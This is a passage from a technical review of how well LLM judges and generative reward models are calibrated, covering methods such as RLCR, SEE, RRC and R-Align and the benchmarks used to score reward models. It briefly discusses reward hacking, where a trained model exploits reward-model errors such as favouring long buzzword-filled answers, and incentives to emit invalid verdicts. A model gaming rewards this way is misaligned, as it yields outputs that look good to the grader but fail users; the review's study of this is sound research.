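where $m$ is the option that most annotators chose. The first term, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, is lowest when the judge's probabilities equal the vote shares. The second is an ordinary log loss on the majority label, which the researchers add to make training more stable.

The second term also introduces some overconfidence. The combined loss is lowest when

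$$q_m = \alpha\,p_m + (1-\alpha).$$

The researchers found that $\alpha = 0.8$ worked best. At that setting, a judge that minimized the loss perfectly would report $0.8\times 0.7+0.2$, or 76%, for a 70–30 split and 68% for a 60–40 split. This still overstates the majority, but the push towards certainty is much milder than with a right-or-wrong reward.

Vote shares from a handful of people are noisy, so the method adds an adversarial step. Before each update, it finds the nearby vote shares that give the judge the highest loss and trains on those instead. The largest allowed change can turn a unanimous vote into one of roughly 80%. This probably has much the same effect as label smoothing, because it penalizes very confident predictions.

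The preprint *Beyond Single-Point Judgment* tests the method on MT-Bench, where people compared two answers and could declare a tie. In this table, lower divergence is better, and accuracy means agreement with the most common human vote.

| Judge | Training | KL divergence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | None on these votes | 2.48 | 68.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | None on these votes | 3.36 | 62.0% |
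| Qwen2.5-7B | Majority label only | 0.83 | 63.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Full method | 0.68 | 63.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | None on these votes | 1.58 | 53.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Majority label only | 0.82 | 61.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Full method | 0.72 | 63.6% |

A judge that always gave each of the three options a probability of one third would have a divergence of at most 1.10. Every judge that wasn't trained on these votes, including GPT-4o, had a higher divergence than that. These judges were usually better than chance at picking the winner, so their probabilities must often have been extreme and wrong.

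The full method did not reduce accuracy on MT-Bench. Across all four data sets and both trained models, accuracy fell only once, by 0.2 points, for Qwen on a task about how two sentences relate. The published abstract nevertheless describes accuracy only as "competitive", whereas the preprint claimed an improvement. The preprint also mentions only a training set and a test set, so the researchers may have chosen $\alpha$ and the size of the adversarial change using the test data, which would make the results look somewhat better than they should.

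It is less clear that vote shares caused the improvement on preferences. Training Qwen on vote shares without the adversarial step gave a divergence of 0.831 on MT-Bench, almost the same as training on the majority label alone (0.833). Adding the step lowered it to 0.675. Vote shares probably made little difference without the step because MT-Bench guarantees only one vote per comparison, and with one vote the vote share and the majority label are identical. On SNLI, a set of sentence pairs with five annotators each, training on vote shares lowered the divergence from 0.715 to 0.334 without any adversarial step. Vote shares seem to help a good deal when there are enough votes to show disagreement.

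A model trained on one vote per pair can still be calibrated. The KL divergence then equals the log loss, which over many similar pairs is lowest when the model predicts the true rate. More votes per pair mainly make the training signal less noisy.

KL divergence suits this question better than accuracy because it penalises false confidence. But like the Brier score, it reflects both calibration and resolution, so its drop from 0.83 to 0.68 could come from an improvement in either. The preprint reports no ECE or Brier score. The training also acts only on the judgement token and doesn't teach the model to reason, so the commitment effect could return if the judge wrote a critique before that token.

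### Matching scores

Many data sets record ratings instead of repeated votes, and a reward model can be trained to reproduce them, as with the graded reward in *HelpSteer3-Preference*. That reward favours the median rating, while a penalty on the squared distance would favour the mean. If half of the annotators rate an answer 1 and half rate it 5, a score of 3 is optimal in either case, just as it would be if everyone had rated the answer 3, so an accurate score may not show that the annotators disagreed.

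A generative judge from the Indian company Gnani.AI shows how easily score accuracy and calibration can be confused. Raj, Pasunuti and colleagues (2026) describe the judge in *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model*. They built it to extend reinforcement learning to tasks without checkable answers, in English and several Indian languages. It has 26 billion parameters, about 4 billion of them active for each token. The judge reasons about two answers, then writes a helpfulness score for each and a ranking that must favour one of them.

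The judge scored 90.8% on RM-Bench, compared with 87.3% for a 235-billion-parameter judge, and most of its lead came from the hard pairs. Raj and colleagues call its helpfulness scores "calibrated", but their discussion supports this with benchmark accuracy rather than by comparing stated probabilities with observed frequencies. That comparison would also need a rule for converting the forced ranking into a probability, because "slightly better" could mean a 55% chance or an 80% chance.

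We can also learn little about human disagreement from the judge's Indian-language training data. Two language models wrote the answers and a third chose the winner for about 98,000 pairs in Hindi, Telugu, Tamil and Malayalam. Raj and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't validated the judge against human preferences in these languages. A judge trained this way could predict the third model's choices very accurately but misjudge how often people agree with them.

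Long reasoning can also be cut off before the judge reaches a verdict. When the same judge's output was limited to 4,096 tokens, this lowered its JudgeBench score from 88.3% to 83.7%. Researchers measuring accuracy can simply count these cases as errors, but measuring calibration requires a stated probability, which a missing verdict doesn't provide. They have to either exclude the pair, which favours easier cases, or assign a default such as 50%.

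### Rewarding honest confidence

Another approach keeps the right-or-wrong reward but adds a penalty for misplaced confidence. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, call their version reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). The model reasons, gives an answer, analyses what might be wrong with it and writes a confidence $q$ between 0 and 1. With $z=1$ for a correct answer and $z=0$ for a wrong one, the reward is

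$$R = z - (q-z)^2.$$

The penalty is the Brier score of the stated confidence. A correct answer with 90% confidence gets a reward of 0.99, and a wrong answer with the same confidence gets −0.81.

Two lines of algebra show why honesty is the best policy. Let $p$ be the probability that the answer is correct. The expected reward is

$$E[R] = p - p(1-q)^2 - (1-p)q^2 = 2pq - q^2 = p^2 - (q-p)^2.$$

For any given answer, the expected reward is highest at $q=p$, where the confidence equals the chance of being right. Its value there is $p^2$, which grows with $p$, so the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be correct. It can't gain by choosing a bad answer and accurately reporting low confidence.

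Applied to a preference pair on which 70% of the labels favour A, the rewards would be:

| Verdict | Stated confidence | Expected right-or-wrong reward | Expected RLCR reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.49 |
| A | 0.99 | 0.70 | 0.41 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.09 |

The right-or-wrong reward is the same for the first two rows, while RLCR gives the honest one a higher reward. The confidence converts directly into a preference probability, so 70% confidence in A means 70% for A, and 70% confidence in B means 30% for A.

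Damani and colleagues warn against replacing the Brier score with the log loss. The log loss has no upper limit, so a model may do better by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong, with zero confidence, than by attempting a hard question. The danger is smaller for verdicts on pairs. Choosing A with 70% confidence and choosing B with 30% confidence incur the same expected log penalty, and the reward for correctness still favours A. However, a model could gain by giving an invalid verdict. On a 60–40 pair, a verdict for A with 60% confidence would earn $0.60-0.67=-0.07$ on average, while an invalid verdict with zero confidence would earn 0. A penalty for invalid output would remove this incentive.

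### How well RLCR works on questions

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some or all of the relevant paragraphs from two thirds of the training examples, so the model often had good reason to be unsure. The table gives results on HotpotQA, followed by averages over six other data sets.

| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | Brier score | ECE | Accuracy elsewhere | Brier score | ECE |
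|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| Right-or-wrong | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Right-or-wrong, with a separate confidence model | 63.0% | 0.22 | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.21 | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.21 |

Compared with right-or-wrong training on HotpotQA, RLCR was 0.9 points less accurate, but its ECE was less than a tenth as large. The right-or-wrong model was wrong 37% of the time and had an ECE of 0.37, so it must have given confidence scores close to 100% on almost every question. Right-or-wrong training made calibration worse on the other data sets, where accuracy hardly changed, but not on HotpotQA, where the untrained model had an ECE of 0.53.

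The improvement in ECE overstates how well RLCR tells correct answers from wrong ones. A model with 62.1% accuracy that stated 62.1% confidence every time would have an ECE of zero and a Brier score of 0.235. RLCR's Brier score was 0.21, so most of the gain on HotpotQA came from getting the average confidence right. A simple temperature correction might have achieved much of that. RLCR did learn something about which answers to doubt. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.69 at giving correct answers more confidence than wrong ones, up from 0.50 for the model trained with a right-or-wrong reward.

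Training on mathematics gave similar results. Accuracy was 72.7% with RLCR and 72.9% with a right-or-wrong reward, but ECE was 0.10 with RLCR and 0.26 with the right-or-wrong reward. A separate confidence model also reached an ECE of 0.10 and had a slightly better Brier score than RLCR (0.15 against 0.17), but it requires a second large model. On tasks outside mathematics, accuracy was 1.6 points lower with RLCR than with the right-or-wrong reward. A version of RLCR that first learned to imitate another model's written doubts was better calibrated but lost 8.7 points of accuracy on those tasks. Damani and colleagues suspect that the preliminary training made it forget other skills.

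The reward affected calibration more than the written analysis of doubts did. When the RLCR model skipped the analysis, its ECE on HotpotQA rose from 0.03 to 0.09, and its output shrank from 249 tokens to 113. Asking the right-or-wrong model to write one lowered its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34. This is encouraging for reward models, since the shorter output kept most of the benefit.

### From answers to preferences

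RLCR addresses the commitment effect in a way that BTPO doesn't, by applying its penalty to the confidence the model states after a single piece of reasoning. The model therefore has to learn how often its own conclusions are right. If critiques that end in "A is clearly better" match the label only 70% of the time, stating 99% confidence after them lowers its reward. A user would need only one critique to get a calibrated probability.

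Vote shares would still be misleading for a model trained with RLCR. RLCR rewards choosing the more likely verdict, so on a pair where A is preferred 70% of the time, an ideally trained model would always choose A. Counting 32 verdicts would give A 100% of the votes, even though each evaluation correctly states 70% confidence. The probability to use is therefore the written confidence for RLCR and the average over critiques for BTPO. Using the wrong one would make a well-trained model look miscalibrated.

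Damani and colleagues tested RLCR on questions with checkable answers, not preference pairs, but their consistency test found a problem that could also affect preferences. When a model gives different answers to the same question on different attempts, its confidence in all of them should add up to at most 1. With RLCR, the totals stayed close to 1 on HotpotQA but often exceeded it on unfamiliar data. A reward model with the same fault might write one critique that gives A an 80% chance of being better and another that gives B an 80% chance. Averaging the two probabilities for A would give 50%, but a user who read only one critique would not see the contradiction.

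*Judging with Confidence* provides the closest evidence on preferences. Li and colleagues retrained a judge with a Brier-based reward, and it had a better Brier score than a temperature-scaled judge. This supports using such rewards for judges, though the scores were measured only against simulated votes.

### Predicting another judge's scores

Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evaluation Is Already There*, adapt RLCR to open-ended answers, but change the meaning of calibration in the process. Their model answers a prompt and then predicts the scores from 0 to 9 that GPT-5.4, acting as judge, will give the answer for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. With $d$ as the average absolute error over the five scores, the reward for a good prediction is

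$$c = \left(1-\frac{d}{9}\right)^2.$$

The paper calls this quantity "calibration". It measures how close the predictions are to the judge's scores, so a value of 0.70 does not mean that an event happens 70% of the time.

The formula also loses the property that makes RLCR work. Suppose the model thinks the judge will give either 2 or 8 for everything, with equal probability. Predicting 5 gets a reward of 0.44. Predicting 2 gets 1 half of the time and 0.11 the other half, which averages 0.56. The model therefore gets a higher expected reward by predicting an extreme than by predicting the middle. Each additional point of error reduces the reward by less than the one before, although the researchers say that squaring puts more pressure on large disagreements. The "Adapted RLCR" baseline uses this reward too, so its results provide little evidence about RLCR's ability to produce honest probabilities.

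Zhang and colleagues' own method, Self-Evaluation Elicitation (SEE), alternates reinforcement learning with a supervised phase. The supervised phase replaces the model's predicted scores with the judge's actual scores and trains the model only on those score tokens, not on the answer. Using 160 different prompts, SEE raised the closeness measure on HelpSteer2, a set of rated answers, from 0.632 to 0.731. Adapted RLCR reached 0.675 with about 5,000 prompts. Zhang and colleagues take the untrained model's fairly high score as evidence that it could already largely predict the judge's scores.

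SEE did not visibly reduce answer quality, and on LC AlpacaEval 2.0 the judge preferred its answers to the untrained model's 59.2% of the time. The methods also ranked in the same order when scored by Claude and Gemini judges. But each result comes from one training run, and every evaluator was a language model. The researchers state that they measured how well the judges agreed with each other, not with human preferences.

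SEE's supervised phase may be more useful for calibration than its reward. Training on the judge's scores with log loss encourages the model to give each digit a probability that matches how often it occurs. A reward model could write its own critiques and then be trained with the same loss on human votes, applied only to the verdict token that follows each critique. CLoud already trains its reward head in a similar way. SEE's deliberate oversampling of rare scores would have to be removed, because the model would learn the inflated frequencies instead of the real ones.

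## Does poor calibration matter when the reward model trains another model?

Whether poor calibration matters depends on how training uses the reward. Best-of-N sampling uses only the order of the answers, so overconfident probabilities do no harm if they leave that order unchanged. Reinforcement learning also responds to the gaps between rewards, but calibration isn't quite the property those gaps need. In the most relevant experiment, the *RRC* team found a much better way to turn a generative reward model's verdicts into rewards. The experiment doesn't show that poor calibration limited the older method.

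### When order is enough

Suppose a reward model gives answers A, B, C and D a 90%, 70%, 60% and 20% chance of beating a reference answer. An overconfident version gives them 99.9%, 99%, 98% and 1%. Best-of-N sampling picks A in both cases because it selects the answer with the highest score.

Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model needs to rank answers reliably but doesn't need to predict the outcome of comparisons accurately. They compare it to neural classifiers, which people rely on for their accuracy even though the classifiers are often overconfident. They apply this argument to methods that sample answers and choose among them, and to contextual bandits, a simple form of reinforcement learning in which each choice earns an immediate reward.

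In more than 12,000 runs, Sun and colleagues compared Bradley–Terry models with ordinary classifiers trained to predict whether an answer won its comparison. They used existing reward models in place of human annotators. The classifiers usually selected better answers, although the Bradley–Terry models did better when fewer than about 10% of the labels were wrong. Every test involved selecting the best of several hundred answers, which depends only on the order of the scores. Sun and colleagues did not test reinforcement learning because it would have required training a separate language model for each run, so their results don't cover that use.

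Sharpening can still hurt best-of-N sampling if it makes the ranking of answers less accurate. When several good answers all score about 99.9%, the selection depends on tiny score differences, which may come from the wording of a single critique.

### Why reinforcement learning uses the gaps

Reinforcement learning with the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model ideally multiplies each answer's starting probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is the reward and $\beta$ is the weight of the penalty. If $\beta=0.1$ and the probabilities above are used as rewards, the graded rewards of 0.9 and 0.6 raise the odds of writing A instead of C by a factor of $e^3$, about 20. The near-binary rewards of 0.999 and 0.98 raise them by a factor of only 1.2. Both sets of rewards rank the answers the same way, but they produce different language models.

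GRPO also normalises the rewards by the group's mean and standard deviation, which for the four answers gives:

| Answer | Graded reward | Advantage | Near-binary reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | +1.18 | 0.999 | +0.60 |
| B | 0.70 | +0.39 | 0.99 | +0.58 |
| C | 0.60 | 0.00 | 0.98 | +0.55 |
| D | 0.20 | −1.57 | 0.01 | −1.73 |

With graded rewards, training pushes the model towards A three times as strongly as towards B, and doesn't push it towards or away from C. With near-binary rewards, training pushes the model towards all three almost equally, so it learns to avoid D but hardly learns that A is better than C.

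If D had been a decent answer with a near-binary reward of 0.97, the normalisation would have caused the opposite problem. The four rewards would differ by less than 0.03, yet their advantages would range from +1.31 to −1.36, so training would give full weight to differences that may be pure noise. *Test-time Calibration Learning for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026), which trains models to state their confidence, subtracts the mean but skips the division for this reason.

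GRPO doesn't need calibrated probabilities, though. Moving every graded reward halfway towards 50%, to 0.70, 0.60, 0.55 and 0.35, doesn't change the advantages, because the normalisation cancels any constant shift or rescaling. Yet if the original probabilities were calibrated, the new ones are badly underconfident. Calibration isn't sufficient either. A model that gives every answer 50% may be perfectly calibrated, but its equal rewards give the trained model nothing to learn from.

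Training depends on the relative size of the gaps between rewards. Wang and colleagues derive this in *RRC*, arguing that reward differences should be proportional to differences in quality. If quality means the Bradley–Terry reward, even calibrated preference probabilities don't meet that standard. Answers whose Bradley–Terry rewards are 4, 2 and 0 points above a reference answer's have about a 98%, 88% and 50% chance of being preferred to it, so a 2-point gap in quality becomes a gap of about 10 percentage points between the first two answers and 38 between the last two.

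Some researchers flatten large rewards on purpose. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) uses a scalar model's rewards to compute the probability that an answer is preferred to each of several reference answers, then uses the average probability as the training reward. Since this average can't exceed 1, raising an already high score adds little to the training reward. That limits reward hacking, in which a language model learns to exploit the reward model's errors.

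*Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024) also caps high rewards, using the logarithm of the same probability. If the reference reward is too low, training saturates early, and if it is too high, the transformation changes almost nothing. Changing the reference reward doesn't alter the order of the answers to a prompt, so training must depend on more than their order.

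The strongest theoretical case against judging a reward model by order alone comes from Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* They prove that training is slow when a reward model barely separates the answers that the language model is likely to write. The time needed to improve by a fixed amount grows at least as fast as

$$\left(\text{average variance of the rewards}\right)^{-1/3}.$$

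If the variance falls by a factor of 1,000, this lower bound on training time rises tenfold. A reward model that ranks every pair correctly can therefore teach arbitrarily slowly, and a much less accurate one can teach faster. (The proof of that comparison uses a simplified language model with a separate adjustable score for every possible answer.)

This result doesn't mean sharpening is always harmful. In the table, sharpening raises the variance of the rewards from 0.065 to 0.18. The variance collapses only when all the answers fall on the same side of the reference, as in the group where D scored 0.97. GRPO then divides by the standard deviation, which restores the size of the signal but enlarges any noise by the same factor.

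### Counting wins instead of reading probabilities

Wang and colleagues trained scalar and generative reward models on the same preference labels from HelpSteer3, but the generative models also learned from the annotators' written explanations. At 3 billion parameters, the generative model was clearly better at ranking answers on RM-Bench and JudgeBench. The researchers then used both types of reward model to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with GRPO. The generative model wrote a critique first, and its reward was the probability it then gave to an answer beating one reference answer.

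The generative reward model lost most of its advantage over the scalar one when each was used to train a language model. The language model trained with the generative one scored 31.4% on AlpacaEval 2 and 7.8% on Arena-Hard v2, compared with 30.5% and 7.0% for the language model trained with the scalar one. AlpacaEval 2 has 805 prompts, so a gap of 0.9 points is well within sampling error. Wang and colleagues attribute the lost advantage to using a comparative judge to produce absolute scores, and name the collapse of its probabilities as one cause.

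Their alternative, Ranking-based Reward Construction (RRC), ignores the probabilities and counts wins. In one version, the reward model compares the eight sampled answers with each other, which takes 28 comparisons, and each answer earns 0.1 per win. In the other, it compares each answer with eight "anchor" answers written in advance by a fixed language model, which takes 64 comparisons. To make the results more reliable, the reward model can judge each comparison eight times and take the majority verdict.

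The headline gains, from 35.8% to 41.3% on AlpacaEval 2 and from 8.0% to 11.2% on Arena-Hard v2, come from an 8-billion-parameter reward model with eight anchors and eight votes. That takes 64 judgements per answer instead of one. Without the repeated votes, the scores were 39.4% and 11.0%. (The 8.0% baseline is a variant that gives its verdict without reasoning. The variant with reasoning scored 7.8%.)

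Extra computation doesn't explain everything, because Wang and colleagues also gave the probability method as many judgements as RRC. These are the results with the 3-billion-parameter reward models (WildBench is another test of open-ended answers):

| Reward | AlpacaEval 2 | WildBench |
|---|---|---|
| Scalar reward | 30.5% | 48.7 |
| Probability after one critique | 31.4% | 50.2 |
| Probability without a critique | 32.4% | 51.7 |
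| Probability averaged over several critiques | 30.1% | 51.4 |
| Majority vote over several critiques | 32.8% | 52.1 |
| Wins against the other answers | 36.4% | 55.6 |
| Wins against anchors | 35.8% | 56.8 |

Counting wins is clearly better, but the table is poor evidence that calibration was the problem. Averaging over critiques should undo the commitment effect and give more graded rewards, yet it lowered the AlpacaEval 2 score by 1.3 points and raised the WildBench score by only 1.2. The coarser majority vote beat it on both. Removing the critique, which also avoids the commitment effect, raised the two scores by only 1.0 and 1.5 points, respectively.

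A simpler explanation is that RRC compares each answer with seven or eight others, while the probability method uses a single reference, however many times it repeats the comparison. If that reference is weak, almost every answer beats it, so the comparison does little to distinguish them. The experiments don't test averaging the probabilities over the same eight anchors, which would have separated the benefit of comparing against more answers from the benefit of ignoring probabilities.

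RRC's success is also weaker evidence that margins matter than Wang and colleagues suggest. They argue that win counts reflect how much better one answer is than another. But if four answers have a consistent order, their wins within the group are always 3, 2, 1 and 0, whether the answers are nearly equal or far apart. The version with repeated votes repairs cycles to enforce such an order, so its rewards contain only rank. With the smaller reward model, it scored 37.8% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 37.5% for the version that uses anchors and the same number of votes. Wins against anchors do contain some information about margins, and the anchor version was slightly ahead on three of the other four benchmarks, but the reward based only on rank did almost as well.

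Wang and colleagues measured the collapse of probabilities toward 0 and 1 only in a side experiment, which used a generative model that scored single answers after reasoning, not the pairwise model that supplied the rewards. The single-answer model gave probabilities below 0.1 in 42.3% of cases, above 0.9 in 46.0% and in between in only 11.7%. The paper reports neither the distribution without reasoning nor an ECE or Brier score, so the experiment doesn't show whether reasoning caused the extremes or how often these confident predictions were wrong.

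### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

A reward model's ranking advantage may also fail to improve the language model it trains because benchmark accuracy is a poor guide to training results. In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained the same 8-billion-parameter language model with each of two generative reward models, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, whose accuracies differed by at most 0.6 points on each of three preference benchmarks. The rewards rose steadily in both runs, but the language model kept improving under Qwen3-14B and deteriorated badly under RRM-32B.

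Overconfident probabilities can't have caused this difference directly. In both runs, the reward was +1 if the judge preferred the new answer to a reference answer and −1 otherwise, regardless of how confident the judge was.

Lai and colleagues attribute the difference to the judges' reasons. In their example, a user describes a presentation that went terribly, and a judge correctly picks the more empathetic answer, but does so because that answer uses bullet points. A language model trained by that judge could learn to write more bullet points instead of being kinder. To measure such cases, the researchers had Gemini-3-Pro check each critique against a reference explanation. On HelpSteer3, RRM-32B gave unsound reasons for 59.0% of its correct verdicts, compared with 40.0% for Qwen3-14B.

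They then correlated benchmark scores with the average performance of the resulting language models. The correlation was between 0.22 and 0.38 for ordinary accuracy, depending on the benchmark, and between 0.92 and 0.96 for the share of verdicts that were both correct and soundly argued. These correlations come from only a handful of reward models, several of them variants of the same two Qwen models, so a single failure such as RRM-32B's can change them a lot.

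A training experiment further supports the explanation. Rewarding Qwen3-14B for correct verdicts alone raised its accuracy on HelpSteer3 from 74.1% to 75.5%, but the share of correct verdicts with unsound reasons also rose, from 40.0% to 46.9%. R-Align rewards the judge only when its verdict is correct and another language model accepts its reasons. It cut the unsound share to 29.2% and reached 76.3% accuracy. Language models trained with the original Qwen3-14B as judge averaged 59.1 over eight benchmarks, compared with 59.4 for those trained with the judge rewarded for verdicts alone and 61.7 for those trained with the R-Align judge.

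*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team, likewise finds that a judge is better at training another model when it is rewarded for agreeing with human reasons as well as for correct verdicts, with a 7% improvement in creative writing on Arena-Hard v2. Rewarding only correct verdicts made the judge's reasons agree less with human ones, and the combined reward reversed that decline.

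Unsound reasons could explain why the generative model in *RRC* was little better than the scalar one for training another model, even though it ranked answers better. They are a less natural explanation for the gain from counting wins, since the same judge supplied both the verdicts and the probabilities. Lai and colleagues didn't measure calibration, so judges with sound reasons may also be better calibrated.

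### Uses that need true probabilities

Calibration matters most when a decision depends on the probability itself. Suppose a developer can accept the reward model's label for a pair or pay a person $1 to check it, and a wrong label costs $5. Checking is then worthwhile whenever the chance of an error exceeds 20%. If the model assigns 99% probability to labels that are right only 70% of the time, the expected cost of accepting one appears to be 5 cents but is actually $1.50. The developer therefore skips checks that would save money on average.

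A developer with a fixed budget can choose which pairs people should review without calibrated probabilities. Sending them the least certain 10% requires only that doubtful pairs have lower confidence than clear ones. This depends on resolution, and any rescaling that keeps the order of confidence selects the same pairs. But the developer won't know how many errors remain among the other 90% without calibrated probabilities or a labelled sample.

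Reinforcement learning can also use uncertainty estimates to give unreliable rewards less weight. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates why this is needed with four answers to a request for a "brief and practical tip". A scalar reward model gives a good, short answer 8.0 and a long one full of buzzwords 20.0. The mean reward for the four answers is 9.0, so GRPO gives the good answer an advantage of −0.15 and the bad one +1.66.

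Pan and colleagues' reward model predicts a range for each reward as well as a single value. They adjust the ranges on held-out data so that, for example, 90% of them contain the true reward, and GRPO then gives answers with wide ranges less influence. This method calibrates ranges rather than preference probabilities, but it serves a similar purpose. They report less reward hacking and better answers on three preference data sets.

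Their guarantee assumes that new answers resemble the held-out data. Reinforcement learning tends to break that assumption because the language model's answers change as it trains. The ranges are most likely to be wrong on unfamiliar answers, where they matter most. *Range-GRPO* (2026) tries to correct for the shift by estimating how the current answers differ from the calibration data. It then compares the answers' reward ranges directly, because reducing each range to its midpoint can penalise an answer whose whole range lies above another's.

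## Which benchmarks would show a trade-off?

To show that reasoning improves accuracy but worsens calibration, a benchmark must score probabilities as well as verdicts and include pairs for which the right probability is well below 100%. None of the main preference benchmarks meets both requirements, although one has suitable pairs.

*RewardBench* (2024) set the usual pattern of scoring reward models by accuracy. A model gets a pair right if it scores the chosen answer above the rejected one, and its final score is a weighted average of accuracies. *RM-Bench* (2024) and JudgeBench have harder pairs but also rank models by accuracy. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) offers four answers instead of two, so guessing scores 25%. *RMB* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) covers 49 kinds of real-world request with over 18,000 pairs. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick,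 Li and colleagues, 2024) introduced Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), which uses votes from Chatbot Arena. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tests whether reward models adapt to different tastes. Accuracy is still the norm in newer benchmarks such as *LEGALREWARDBENCH* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), which compares reward models on 1,331 pairs of answers to Chinese legal tasks.

| Benchmark | Source of the labels | What it scores | Scores preference probabilities? |
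|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | Hand-checked older data, plus pairs with a deliberately bad answer | Accuracy | No |
| RM-Bench | Correctness, with subtle errors in the losing answer | Accuracy | No |
| JudgeBench | Correctness | Accuracy | No |
| RMB | Scores from GPT-4 | Accuracy on pairs and longer lists | No |
| PPE | Votes by website users, and answers that a program can check | 12 metrics | No, but it has a Brier score for chatbot rankings |
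| RewardBench 2 | Programs, language models and manual checks | Accuracy, and reward gaps in one subset | No |
| RMGAP | Language models that write answers in set styles | Accuracy and consistency | No |
| LegalRewardBench | Automatic scores that a human annotator confirmed | Accuracy | No |

### How benchmarks remove disagreement

Most of these benchmarks give each pair one correct verdict, even where people would disagree. For RMB, GPT-4 listed five features a good answer to each request should have, then scored the answers on a five-point scale. The higher-scoring answer was labeled the winner. When three annotators compared a sample of 200 pairs, their choices matched the label on 75.4% of the helpfulness pairs and 78.0% of the harmlessness pairs. The figures for RewardBench were 74.8% and 89.1%.

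On helpfulness, people preferred the answer RMB labels as worse about a quarter of the time. A reward model that had learned to imitate GPT-4 could justifiably assign 99% probability to RMB's labels, while a model of human preferences should often assign closer to 75%. The benchmark would reward the first model and would not penalise its confidence.

Malik and colleagues designed RewardBench 2 to avoid contested pairs. They object that labels based on pairwise preferences are subjective, so they build most of the benchmark around answers that are objectively right or wrong. In the factuality category, two language models judge each answer independently, and the answer gets a label only if they agree. Programs check whether answers follow precise instructions, such as avoiding the letter "u". In the safety category, the researchers were deliberately conservative where users might disagree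 about what a model should do.

RMGAP starts from the observation that people have different tastes, but it tests whether a reward model can follow a stated preference, not whether it can predict how people would split when none is stated. For each prompt, language models write four answers in different styles, and a language model then writes a new prompt to suit each answer. For a question about armed robbery, the terse, formal answer gets a prompt asking for a precise legal definition, and the long, casual one gets a prompt about a safety workshop for teenagers. Because each new prompt states a preference, only one answer is right, which removes the uncertainty that different tastes create. The labels also depend heavily on language models, since Zhou and Li inspected only 20% of the instances by hand.

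Huang and colleagues filtered disagreement out of LegalRewardBench twice. They first kept only pairs in which the winner's automatic score was at least 10% above the loser's, then dropped any pair where a human annotator disagreed with the result. In a blind check of 5% of the remaining pairs, annotators still agreed with each other only about 80% of the time.

The same study also tested five language models with reasoning switched on and off, with each pair judged in both orders. Four became more accurate with reasoning, by 0.6 to 1.7 points, and one became less accurate by 0.9 points. This comparison could have shown sharpening, but the researchers recorded only accuracy, which would not change if a model's preference probabilities all jumped from 80% to 99.9%.

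### Scores that resemble calibration

PPE is the only one of these benchmarks that includes a Brier score, but the score doesn't apply to pairs of answers. PPE computes seven metrics on human votes and five on questions with checkable answers. One of the seven is accuracy on individual votes, and the other six, including the Brier score, measure how well the reward model ranks the 20 chatbots that wrote the answers.

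*From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (Li, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) introduced this Brier score to compare tests of chatbots. It scores the predicted probability that one chatbot ranks above another. Researchers estimate that probability by repeatedly resampling the judgements and recalculating the ranking, so it depends largely on how many judgements they have. If one chatbot wins 55% of its comparisons with another, the probability that it is the better one is about 84% after 100 comparisons and nearly 100% after 10,000, while its chance of winning the next comparison stays at 55%.

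The published numbers confirm that this can't be a Brier score for individual pairs. When a model picks the wrong winner, it has given the actual winner a probability below 50%, so its squared error is at least 0.25. Athene-RM-70B, a scalar model, was right on 66.6% of the votes, so its Brier score for pairs would be at least 0.084, but PPE lists 0.07.

Frick and colleagues also tested which metrics predict success in training. They used nine reward models to train copies of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, then collected 12,190 human votes on the results. Accuracy on human preferences was the best predictor. This supports ranking reward models by accuracy, but it provides little evidence about the value of calibration, because the training used only the order of the scores. For each prompt, DPO trained the language model to prefer the answer the reward model scored highest out of 16 over a random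 lower-ranked one.

The Ties subset of RewardBench 2 comes closer to measuring calibration. It has 102 prompts with several equally good answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow", which has seven. The score combines whether the reward model rates every correct answer above every wrong one and whether the gap between correct and wrong answers exceeds the gap between the best- and worst-scoring correct answers. Malik and colleagues describe this as being well calibrated between equally valid answers.

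But the test result doesn't depend on the scale of the rewards. Suppose the correct colours get rewards from 4.4 to 5.0, and the best wrong answer gets 3.0. The model passes because the gap of 1.4 between the lowest-scoring correct colour and the best wrong answer exceeds the spread of 0.6 among the correct colours. Multiplying all the rewards by ten changes these figures to 14 and 6, so the model still passes. But its predicted probability that people prefer the highest-scoring correct colour to the lowest-scoring one rises from 65% to 99.8%, when it should be about 50%.

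Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, writes that benchmarks such as RewardBench 2 don't consider calibration, and recommends that future ones do. RewardBench 2's Ties subset gives limited information about calibration, but *Beyond Rubrics* (2026), a study of reward modelling, leaves it out because it doesn't fit the study's evaluation format.

RMGAP reports a trade-off for generative reward models, but between accuracy and consistency. Each preference in the benchmark has three differently worded prompts, and a reward model is consistent if it ranks the four answers identically under all three. These are the results for the strongest scalar model and two large language models:

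| Reward model | Method | Pairwise accuracy | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | Scalar reward | 70.0% | 58.0% |
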